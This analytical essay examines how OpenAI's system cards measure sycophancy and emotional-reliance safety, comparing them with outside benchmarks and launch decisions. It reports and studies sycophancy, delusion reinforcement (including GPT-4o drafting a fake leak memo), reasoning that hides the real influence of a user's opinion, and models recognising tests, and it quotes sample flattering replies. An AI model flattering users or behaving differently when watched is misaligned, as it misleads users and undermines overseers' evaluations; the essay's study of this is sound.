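When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it was also working on emotional dependency and mental distress. It said these were hard to measure, partly because they seemed to be rare. It was asking clinicians and researchers in human-computer interaction to comment on its definitions and methods.

OpenAI published the first results on 27 October in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On 3 October, it had released an update to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's fast default model, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI wrote that this work had led to 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its desired behaviour.

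OpenAI also added two sets of conversations to its Production Benchmarks, offline safety tests made from difficult conversations that resemble real use. One set covers emotional reliance and the other mental health, meaning conversations with signs that the user may have isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. A grading model checks each answer against OpenAI's content policy. The score, not_unsafe, is the share of answers that do not break the policy.

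| Test | GPT-5 Instant, 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, 3 October 2025 | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 95% |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | 90% |

These gains are large, but the test favours newer models because OpenAI built it around cases in which its existing models were not giving ideal answers. If a model handles a certain kind of message badly half the time, and a tester keeps only the messages on which it failed, the same model would pass about half of them on a second try without having improved. This effect could explain part of the gain, but hardly all of a rise from 27% to 93%. OpenAI also said that the error rates do not represent average use.

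The August column shows that a good sycophancy score did not guarantee that the model would respond well to someone with delusions. When OpenAI launched gpt-5-main, its sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. Eight days later, the 15 August version of the default model gave an acceptable answer in only 27% of the mental health cases. The tests differ in difficulty, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

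OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) explains that the offline conversations are typically very long and already contain bad answers from past models. The model under test writes the next answer, which shows whether it can break out of a bad pattern that another model started, but not whether it would have started one itself.

OpenAI supplemented these tests with online measurements of emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm during A/B tests. It warned that the results had wide error bars because such bad answers are extremely rare and the trials were fairly small. It keeps measuring after launch to get a more precise estimate.

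### Simulated conversations

In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes. Each conversation can therefore take a different course, which addresses the main weakness of the fixed conversations. The simulated users are realistic but adversarial, and the tests cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

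This design suits problems that build up gradually. A model might answer a lonely user well at first, become a little more intimate with each message, and end up presenting itself as the only one who understands. A fixed transcript can't show this because the earlier answers aren't the model's own, as they would be in a simulated conversation.

OpenAI also changed the scoring. It grades only the final answer in the fixed tests but every answer in the simulated ones, for which it publishes the share of answers that comply with its policies. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.992 on emotional reliance, up from 0.952 for GPT-5.2 Instant.

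The score of 0.992 is the share of answers that passed, so the share of conversations with at least one bad answer could be well above 0.8%. If each conversation had 20 answers and failures were independent, it would be about 15% (1 − 0.992²⁰). Failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would go wrong, but each of those would contain more bad answers. OpenAI did not publish the length of the conversations or the share with at least one failure. The simulated users also try to cause trouble, so neither the score for answers nor a rate for conversations would apply to ordinary use.

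Scores are even harder to compare over time. OpenAI listed GPT-5.1 Instant's score for nonviolent illicit behaviour as 0.656 in March and 0.907 in May. It cautioned that it tests the latest versions of older models and that the evaluations vary. By September 2026, OpenAI was advising readers not to compare scores between cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Readers can therefore compare models within one table, but can't reliably track changes across tables.

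OpenAI has since broadened its tests of emotional conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, it reported a separate emotional reliance test for users under 18, for whom its policy is stricter. It also trains the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships. On 23 September 2026, it released MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark made with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies, while people also ask about everyday stress and difficult relationships. It says those conversations require accuracy, practical judgment and respect for people's agency. Flattering answers often lack accuracy and judgment, so the benchmark is closer to the April 2025 problem than a test for psychosis is. But it covers only mental health, and much of what people ask ChatGPT to praise,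 such as essays and business plans, is unrelated to that.

### Sycophancy in the later system cards

The table below lists the kinds of results in the safety sections of seven cards and addenda. "Fixed" means prepared conversations, "simulated" means conversations with a simulated user, and "online" means samples or reviews of real use. Besides the documents already discussed, the table covers OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

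| Model and date | Sycophancy | Emotional reliance | Mental health | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant update, October 2025 | None | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | None | Fixed, online | Fixed, online | Fixed, online |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | None | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | None | Simulated | Simulated | Fixed, simulated, online |
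| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | None | Simulated | Simulated | Fixed, simulated |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | None | Simulated, online | Simulated, online | Fixed, simulated, online |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None | Simulated, under-18 test | Simulated | Fixed, simulated, under-18 test |

The entry for GPT-6 Astra also covers the card's long alignment section, where a sycophancy test might well have appeared. In that section, OpenAI tested whether the model respects restrictions, reports honestly on its work and avoids unauthorised actions. The appendix covers tests of the same behaviours in the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. None of these tests measures whether a model agrees with users too readily.

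There is less evidence on GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6. The table does not cover their cards, and a sycophancy result in either would narrow the gap. In the introduction to the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI (2026) wrote only that the model had gone through its "full suite of predeployment safety evaluations" and did not specify whether these covered sycophancy.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, have headings for MentalHealthBench and the simulated conversations. Their headings on model safety, health and hallucination do not mention sycophancy, but a sycophancy result could be under a broader heading. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, may also contain one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, went through that card under twenty headings, none of them about sycophancy, but he wrote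 that he had tried to skip results that looked exactly as expected, and a good sycophancy score might be one of those.

OpenAI may still test for sycophancy before every launch without publishing the results. It had already scored sycophancy in training and measured it in live traffic, so it had little reason to abandon that work. But it published other results from the same launches in detail, including many unflattering ones, so general secrecy is unlikely to be the reason for the omission. A more likely reason is how OpenAI organises its tests. The Production Benchmarks measure breaches of content policy, and telling someone that a mediocre poem is wonderful presumably doesn't breach it. Sycophancy is a fault under the Model Spec, and the cards have no regular section for such faults.

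### How a flattering answer can pass

Suppose a user shares the first chapters of a dull novel and says they plan to quit their job on Friday, remortgage the house and publish it. ChatGPT answers, "This is extraordinary work, and you're right to back yourself. Tell your partner and your friends tonight, because they'll want to be part of this."

The answer directs the user to other people, as OpenAI wants a model to do when someone is becoming too attached, and does not encourage dependence on the chatbot. The user shows no sign of delusion, mania or suicidal thoughts, so the answer should pass the tests for emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. But it is sycophantic, and it could lead the user to lose a job and a home.

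An answer can also fail in the opposite way, by being candid about the user's novel but encouraging the user to rely on ChatGPT and distrust other people. For example, ChatGPT might say, "The book isn't ready, and your friends are too polite to tell you. Bring your drafts to me instead." This answer should pass a good sycophancy test but fail a good emotional reliance test.

OpenAI could defend its change of emphasis by arguing that some flattery is far more dangerous than the rest. The mental health test directly covers cases like that of the April user who had stopped taking medication, which might go unnoticed in a general sycophancy score that also counts hundreds of overpraised essays. With limited time before a launch, it makes sense to test first for answers that could contribute to a death.

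This is a good argument for adding the new tests, but not for leaving out the old score. The April update also flattered people who were not in crisis. A model that becomes slightly more agreeable in every conversation might not break the mental health policy more often, at least at first, so a sycophancy score could give earlier warning. The score would also help OpenAI interpret the new tests. If results on the emotional reliance test improved while sycophancy got worse, engineers would know they had taught the model to recommend friends and therapists without making it more honest.

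### Tests that come close

Some other tests in the cards can also catch some sycophancy. OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. If a model notes three serious flaws in a user's plan while reasoning, then calls the plan excellent in its answer, the answer would be both deceptive and sycophantic. But if the model praises the plan just as much in its reasoning, a deception test would miss the sycophancy, however extreme.

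For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI piloted a method that would suit testing for sycophancy well. It took conversations broadly representative of recent use, with identifying details removed, and had the new model write a new final answer for each. It then labelled these answers automatically to estimate, before release, how the model would behave in ordinary use. For example, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of answers would comply with its harassment policy, meaning about 466 per million would breach it.

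The published results cover disallowed content and deception. Adding a label for sycophancy would have given OpenAI an absolute rate without first exposing the public to a flattering model in an A/B test. Because the new model writes only one answer per conversation, the method can't measure flattery that builds up over many messages. OpenAI also acknowledged that traffic changes over time and that it can't perfectly reconstruct the original conditions. But its earlier research had found that the method could predict very large changes in how often a behaviour occurs, and the April update might well have caused such a change in sycophancy.

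Another test comes closer to measuring sycophancy, though OpenAI uses it for a different purpose. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", one of a group of tests in which OpenAI adds something to a question and checks whether a second model can tell that the addition influenced the answer. The second model has access to the tested model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Judging by the name, the addition in Patient Opinion is the patient's own view.

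OpenAI found that the addition shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, while the chain of thought gave a justification that looked independent. Moving towards the user's opinion and then producing separate reasons for it closely resembles sycophancy. OpenAI normally omits a result of this kind if the addition had a detectable effect in fewer than 10% of cases, so the inclusion of this one suggests that the effect reached that level at most settings for both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor.

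That is not enough for a sycophancy score, because patients' opinions can contain useful medical information, and a good doctor would sometimes change an answer because of them. OpenAI published how well the influence of these opinions could be detected. It did not publish how often the influence made the answer worse, though it evidently has much of the data needed to calculate this.

All offline tests face another difficulty as models improve, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In simulated coding work based on tasks from OpenAI's own staff, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed that it recognised a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the next card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. These figures do not come from mental health or sycophancy tests, where the rate could be higher or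 lower. They still strengthen the case for repeating the August 2025 online measurement, because real conversations contain no artificial test for a model to recognise.

### Tests of the Model Spec

To cover the whole document, the fuller Model Spec tests that OpenAI promised in May 2025 would have to include its instruction against sycophancy.

None of the seven documents in the table gives a score for that instruction in its safety sections. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI wrote that it teaches the Model Spec by having the model work through a large and varied set of examples, with the aim of developing judgment that carries over to new situations. OpenAI did not follow this description with a measure of how well the model had learned the whole specification, although it tested several specific behaviours elsewhere in the card.

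The evaluations for users under 18 come closest to an adherence test. OpenAI turns the Model Spec's principles for how models should treat teenagers into specific safety rules, then tests how well a model follows them. The tests cover emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. They show that OpenAI can write rules for part of the specification and publish results for each model, but it has not done this for sycophancy in these cards. Results published elsewhere would also count towards the promise, since OpenAI never said they would appear in a system card.

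A basic test wouldn't be hard to design. The tester could submit the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and ask for a mark out of ten. If the model gives it an 8 as the user's work and a 6 as the stranger's, the two-point difference measures flattery. The tester doesn't need to know what mark the essay deserves, which is the hardest problem in grading sycophancy, but the test would miss a model that overpraises everyone. To catch that, OpenAI would also need essays that experienced teachers had marked, and it would have to publish how far the model's marks were above theirs.

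## What outside tests of ChatGPT's sycophancy have found

Outside researchers have compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 using their own prompts and graders, and their results support OpenAI's report that GPT-5 was less sycophantic. The results differ on how much less, mainly because the researchers counted different behaviours. One of these was accepting a user's doubtful assumptions, which GPT-5 usually did more than GPT-4o. It is harder to tell whether the gains lasted, because the most detailed test of OpenAI's newest models did not include GPT-4o.

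### Three behaviours under one name

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use the word for different things. In 44 papers it covered open agreement with a mistaken claim that a reader could check, while in only 12 did it cover open praise of the user's abilities or character. The choice of definition can reverse a model's ranking. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark of whether models give in to factual rebuttals, and the least on one of social validation.

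Tests of ChatGPT have mostly measured whether it agrees with false claims, praises or validates the user, or encourages delusions over many messages. These behaviors can occur separately. For example, a student might write, "I've proved that 0.999… is less than 1. My lecturer won't discuss it, so I emailed the whole department to call her a fraud. I think they're hiding something." The two numbers are equal, the email was unfair, and nothing points to a cover-up. The table shows grades for three possible answers.

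| Possible answer | False claim | Praise and validation | Delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The numbers are equal, so your proof has a mistake in it. But it took courage to send that email, and few people think as independently as you do." | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| "You're right, 0.999… never quite reaches 1. But the email was unfair to her, and I see no sign that anyone is hiding anything." | Fail | Pass | Pass |
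| Thirty messages later: "The numbers are equal, as I said. Let's list the emails they ignored, so you can show when the cover-up began." | Pass | Pass | Fail |

A tester would pass the first and third answers if they checked only the mathematics, and would never see the third if they graded only the opening reply.

### Agreement with false claims

Evidence on false claims is limited. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, includes GPT-5.4-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. In single-message tests, it gave in to a user's wrong answer 78.9% of the time under the type of pressure labelled "statement", 51.0% under "authority" and 17.9% under "conviction". The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 also varied widely by type of pressure, from 14.4% to 60.4%.

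These figures may not apply to ChatGPT's larger default models, and they don't show whether OpenAI's models have improved since GPT-4o. But the rate of agreement differed fourfold between two ways of pressing the same kind of error, so a single rate of agreement with false claims means little unless the tester also publishes the prompts.

### Praise and validation

Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, funded its own comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 after complaints that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic. Its 490 evaluators held 850 conversations on personal subjects, such as sensitive life advice and venting, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They marked GPT-4o as having a sycophancy problem 9% of the time and GPT-5 2% of the time. That is a fall of about 78%, or between 71% and 84% allowing for rounding in Surge AI's figures.

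In one of these conversations, the evaluator wrote about having no success in dating. GPT-4o mostly offered reassurance, while GPT-5 suggested working on self-awareness and asking trusted friends for feedback. The evaluator preferred GPT-5. But evaluators could mark only flattery they noticed and minded, and people may not notice or mind flattery that works on them.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, used a yardstick that does not depend on the recipient. They gave 11 models four sets of prompts:

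- 3,027 open-ended requests for advice
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases in which the community had decided that they did
- 3,777 statements that rest on a doubtful assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me"
- 1,591 conflicts, each told once from either side

GPT-4o graded the answers. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time on each measure, and other grading models gave similar scores.

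For the first two sets, a model's score is the share of its answers that show a behaviour minus the share of human answers that do. People validated the asker in 22% of their replies to the advice questions, so GPT-4o's score of 0.56 means it did so in about 78% of its answers, and GPT-5's 0.44 means about 66%. The researchers had no human answers for the doubtful assumptions, so they subtracted 0.5 instead.

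Because the test presents each conflict from both sides, the tester doesn't need to judge who was right. If a model tells each party that they did nothing wrong, its answer favors whoever is asking. GPT-4o did this in 40% of the conflicts and GPT-5 in 22%.

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on 8 of the study's 11 measures. The other three all concern framing, which is whether the model accepts the assumptions built into a prompt. GPT-5 failed to challenge doubtful assumptions about 95% of the time, compared with about 84% for GPT-4o. No other model tested had a higher rate than GPT-5.

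The two kinds of result are compatible, because a model can answer a question directly and still never question what the user takes for granted. GPT-5 was direct when one person asked whether it was wrong to expect pay from a brother's business while looking after their sick mother. It replied that the expectation was "misplaced", while GPT-4o sympathised with the asker's frustration and good motives.

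Ye and colleagues cite these results as evidence that GPT-5 "remains substantially sycophantic" in personal advice, despite OpenAI's report. The conflicts told from both sides support that claim, but it is less certain for the other measures. In their survey of 106 experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts were divided on whether a gentle tone or softened criticism counts as sycophancy. The framing test included the statement "I still believe he was my soulmate", which many kind and honest people would not challenge.

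### Delusions in long conversations

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant both in ChatGPT and through the API, which lets developers send messages to a model from their own software. They tested each model both ways with the same 14 opening messages, for a total of 56 conversations. The messages involved conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, and homemade science. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, simulated the user for 20 turns. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

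Two assistants and GPT-5 each graded every reply. They looked for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing a delusion and harmful advice) and four helpful ones, such as pushing back and referring the user to outside help. They scored each instance from 1 to 3 according to its strength.

In ChatGPT, GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviours was about three times GPT-5's. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering, and later remarked that the memo looked like a real leak. GPT-5 also timed its referrals to outside help better. Both models made about the same number of referrals, but GPT-4o's peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on.

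GPT-5 still averaged a sycophancy score of nearly 1 per reply, which could mean one mild instance in every reply or one strong instance in every third reply. It pushed back more than GPT-4o did, but was still more likely to flatter the user than to push back.

The study has only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and its two human graders agreed only moderately (their scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of 0.41). These weaknesses probably don't explain a threefold gap, particularly since the main results were the same whether people or GPT-5 did the grading, but they might explain the smaller differences.

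Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in early summer 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, and found that GPT-4.1 tended to agree with apparently delusional users, especially in longer conversations. This suggests that sycophancy extended beyond GPT-4o. GPT-5 was not yet out, so the tests can't show whether it was less sycophantic.

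### How large the improvement was

OpenAI reported that sycophancy fell by 64% on its fixed set of messages and by 69% to 75% in live traffic. Some outside tests found larger reductions, and others found smaller ones. *ELEPHANT* subtracts a human or 50% baseline from some of its rates, and the table shows those rates with the baseline added back.

| Study | Behaviour | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Relative change |
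|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Evaluator marks a sycophancy problem | 9% | 2% | −78% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Harmful behaviours in ChatGPT, weighted by strength | About 3 times GPT-5's score | – | About −67% |
| Cheng, Yu and colleagues | Clears both sides of the same conflict | 40% | 22% | −45% |
| Cheng, Yu and colleagues | Validates the user in reply to an advice question | 78% | 66% | −15% |
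| Cheng, Yu and colleagues | Leaves a doubtful assumption unchallenged | 84% | 95% | +13% |

Outside tests confirm that ChatGPT improved on most behaviours, but they confirm the size of the improvement OpenAI reported only for noticeable flattery and for conversations that drift into delusion. The gains were smaller for routine validation and for taking the user's side, and there were none for framing. These results don't show that OpenAI's figures were wrong, because without its grading rubric outsiders can't tell which of these behaviours it counted.

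OpenAI also used a later version of GPT-4o as its baseline, from August 2025. Cheng, Yu and colleagues used one from November 2024, months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. If the November version was less sycophantic than the August one, their comparison would understate the improvement that OpenAI measured.

### Whether it lasted

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In each of 390 conversations designed to draw out sycophancy, a simulated user sent five messages, adapting each one to the model's last reply. Some users simply insisted, some cited their seniority, and others asked for a draft that overstated their case. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, judged whether the replies followed the evidence and kept praise and blame in proportion. Its scores agreed with human labels about as well as human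 labelers agreed with each other.

GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4% of the conversations, close to the lowest rate (26.2%, for xAI's Grok 4.6) and far below the highest (64.4%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash). The rate should be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers built two candidates for each scenario and preferred the one that had made another model fail.

Across the eight models, 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply. *ELEPHANT* grades a single answer to each prompt, so it would miss nearly all failures of this kind. The result also supports OpenAI's move towards simulated conversations.

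*FIGS* did not compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-4o or GPT-5, so it can't show whether Astra kept the gains of August 2025. It found that Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, is among the more resistant models on the market but still gives way in more than a quarter of hard cases.

Two economists, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), report a longer but cruder series in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They wrote 60 opening messages, each describing a decision and which way the user was leaning, and sent them to 102 models from 17 companies. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna. Claude models then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each answer.

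Every model gave more arguments for than against. Since 2024, the average share of supporting arguments has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from no change (p = 0.77). Separate ratings of flattery and agreement showed no significant trend. The results show no sign that chatbots in general became more even-handed after the April 2025 scandal, but they cover the whole industry, so a fall at OpenAI could be hidden by rises elsewhere.

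### What tests outside the app miss

Most of these researchers used the API, where a model answers without ChatGPT's system prompt, memory or personality settings. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviours was nearly twice as high through the API as in ChatGPT, and that it referred users to help 40 times more often in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, behaving somewhat worse in ChatGPT. Tests through the API may therefore exaggerate how much users gained from the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. This includes Surge AI's figures of 9% and 2%, which came from testing the same two models through the API.

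Part of the difference may come from the system prompt. When Pulipaka and colleagues added a prompt telling GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%. The prompt also made its answers colder. Failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5% in 110 further conversations written to test whether a model acknowledges the feelings users share and respects their choices. The student with the proof, for example, might now hear only that the numbers are equal and the email was wrong, without any acknowledgement of being ignored by a lecturer.

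A prompt written for both accuracy and warmth reduced sycophancy failures to 8.2% without making the answers colder, though the researchers had tuned it against their own grading rules. In 2025, OpenAI's Joanne Jang had called system prompts too blunt for reducing sycophancy. These results partly support her view, since the simple instruction was blunt and only the carefully tuned prompt avoided making the answers colder.

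Conlon and Schwardmann ran their experiments through the API with a system prompt that imitated ChatGPT's style, then compared the results with answers collected from ChatGPT itself. Memory is harder to imitate. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, so they could not test memory, which they suspect helps to reinforce delusions. The earlier finding by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that a profile of the user makes models more agreeable is consistent with that suspicion. These tests do not represent users with months of stored history, who may be the people most at risk.

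A model's name also doesn't reliably show which version a researcher tested. In mid-August 2025, GPT-5's results for 14 opening messages showed roughly ten times more harmful behaviours than helpful ones. When Kirgis and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the same messages through the API in early October, helpful behaviours far outnumbered harmful ones. The reversal fits the gains OpenAI reported for its 3 October update to GPT-5 Instant, and it means a test from August could be out of date by October.

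### What people prefer

Surge AI's evaluators found fewer sycophancy problems in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o but slightly preferred GPT-4o, by 48% to 43%, with 9% undecided. That gap is too small to support Surge AI's description of it as "a clear preference". If the evaluators had no real preference, a gap at least this wide would occur about one time in eight in a sample of 850 conversations.

It also doesn't show that the evaluators preferred flattery itself. They marked GPT-4o as sycophantic in fewer than one conversation in ten, so most of its wins must have come from something else, such as its more casual and human phrasing, or from flattery that nobody marked as a problem. One evaluator said that GPT-4o felt like talking to a friend, and many users who lost access to it that August said much the same.

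*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people like sycophancy. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version took the user's side about as often as commercial models do. Compared with the other group, its users rated the answers 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. A second experiment, in which 804 people read answers to invented conflicts, showed the same pattern.

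Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found that people rated chatbots slightly lower when the chatbots were told to support their leanings. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans made decisions about matters such as investing, saving and sharing money, and held about 10,000 short chats with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In half of the chats, the system prompt told the model to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. People rated this version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance.

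They rated GPT-5.2 above GPT-4o by wider margins, 0.18 points for usefulness and 0.12 for enjoyment. This shows that people can prefer a newer model that doesn't flatter them more, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sycophancy, because GPT-5.2 is a better model in many ways.

The two experiments may have reached different results because they made different comparisons. Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared ordinary sycophancy with none, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with a higher level. People may like about as much validation as chatbots already give and tire of more, which is how Conlon and Schwardmann interpret their result. The subject probably matters too, since someone who has quarrelled with a friend wants to hear that they were right, while someone deciding how to divide an investment mostly wants information.

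The money decisions support that second explanation. Even with the ordinary chatbot, 62% of its arguments supported the way the user already leaned. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who made the same decisions without a chat. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chats would move people further apart. The convergence disappeared with the more sycophantic version.

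The data that developers train on also lean towards flattery on personal matters. Cheng, Yu and colleagues examined pairs of answers to 1,445 requests for advice in three public datasets of human preferences. The preferred answers validated the user 38% of the time and the rejected ones 33%. The difference is small, but it is repeated over the many comparisons used in training. A company that chose between GPT-4o and GPT-5 only on preference ratings like Surge AI's would have had a slight reason to keep the more sycophantic model.

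## Launch decisions when the evidence conflicts

In May 2025, OpenAI promised that a behaviour problem could stop a launch even if users in an A/B test liked the model. New versions of ChatGPT often did better than their predecessors on one safety test and worse on another, so OpenAI soon had to decide whether to launch models with mixed results. Between November 2025 and May 2026, it released four updates that did at least slightly worse on mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. In September 2026, it cancelled a model's launch because of behaviour problems that had little to do with flattery.

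The table compares each model with its predecessor, using OpenAI's figures from the launch. Failure rates are one minus the not_unsafe score, so a score of 0.923 becomes 7.7%. OpenAI chose hard prompts, and failures are much rarer in ordinary use. An asterisk marks results from simulated conversations.

| Release | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm | A/B tests on these topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
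| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Slightly worse | Slightly worse | No decline reported | Mental health slightly better, emotional reliance worse, self-harm unchanged, all with low confidence |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, December 2025 | 11.7% → 0.5% | 5.5% → 6.2% | 7.5% → 6.2% | None given |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 31.6% → 8.5% | 21.5% → 4.5% | 6.3% → 3.7% | None given |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | 0% → 1.5%* | 4.8% → 0.8%* | 7.7% → 10.5%; 8.0% → 8.9%* | No increase in bad self-harm answers |
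| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Largely comparable* | No significant change* | 11.6% → 12.2% | No increase in bad answers on any of the three |

### A warmer GPT-5

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold. On 15 August, eight days after the launch, OpenAI announced on X that it was making GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". It said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality.

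OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April, so its later statement that there was "no rise" in sycophancy is evidence that it had begun to check personality changes for it. But OpenAI published no scores with the announcement, and there may have been an increase too small for the test to detect.

The sycophancy test also missed a more serious problem. The 15 August version of GPT-5 Instant, dated the day of the announcement, was the poorly scoring baseline in OpenAI's October results on mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI gave no scores for the 7 August version, so the warmer tone may not have caused the poor results.

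### Code Orange and GPT-5.1

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he told all staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

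Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reported that ChatGPT's usage had levelled off since the summer, while Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. The column argued that OpenAI had reduced engagement by making ChatGPT less sycophantic, and that the company was increasingly settling internal disagreements in favor of growth. Its writer disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor, but the target comes from OpenAI's own memo.

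A target for daily users makes it harder to hold back a model that users like. HH, the update OpenAI withdrew in April, had stood out in A/B tests partly because people came back to it daily. A company can still meet such a target without flattering users, since people also return to a chatbot because it is useful.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November and described the Instant model as "more conversational" than its predecessor. OpenAI reported in its addendum that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on mental health and emotional reliance, though better than the August one. The A/B tests also pointed to a decline on emotional reliance, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI said it was investigating further and committed to improving the models. It did not say how large a decline would have stopped the launch.

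"Slightly worse" can mean many more failures when a score is near the top of its scale. On emotional reliance, the October model scored 0.976 and GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945 in OpenAI's December card, so the failure rate rose from 2.4% to 5.5%. On mental health, it rose from 7.4% to 11.7%. Both comparisons are rough because the scores come from different cards and results vary between runs.

Comparing a model with its predecessor can also make a poor result look good. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking had improved on mental health. A month later, it published a score of 0.684 for the same model, which means the model answered almost a third of the hard prompts unacceptably. If its November score was similar, it looked like an improvement only because its predecessor had scored even lower.

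### GPT-5.2 and the code red

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, and in early December Altman declared a "code red". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported that he wanted side projects such as the video generator Sora paused for eight weeks while staff improved ChatGPT. His memo called for "better use of user signals", which include one-click ratings of the kind OpenAI had added to GPT-4o's training in April. An employee who had worked on GPT-4o recalled that training on such signals had given daily use a "'wow' bump". Altman believed the company had since dealt with the worst side effects.

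Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that Altman also wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena. LM Arena was formerly called Chatbot Arena, where Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the more agreeable answer won more often. A team that trains a model to win those votes has a small incentive to make it agree too readily.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees had reportedly asked for more time to improve it. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* reported that Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that the company had rushed. She said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. Kahn (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI aims to silence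 concerns it is falling behind* that businesses had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished the model before the code red. So the memo's request for better use of user signals probably came too late to shape GPT-5.2, though it could have influenced the 2026 models.

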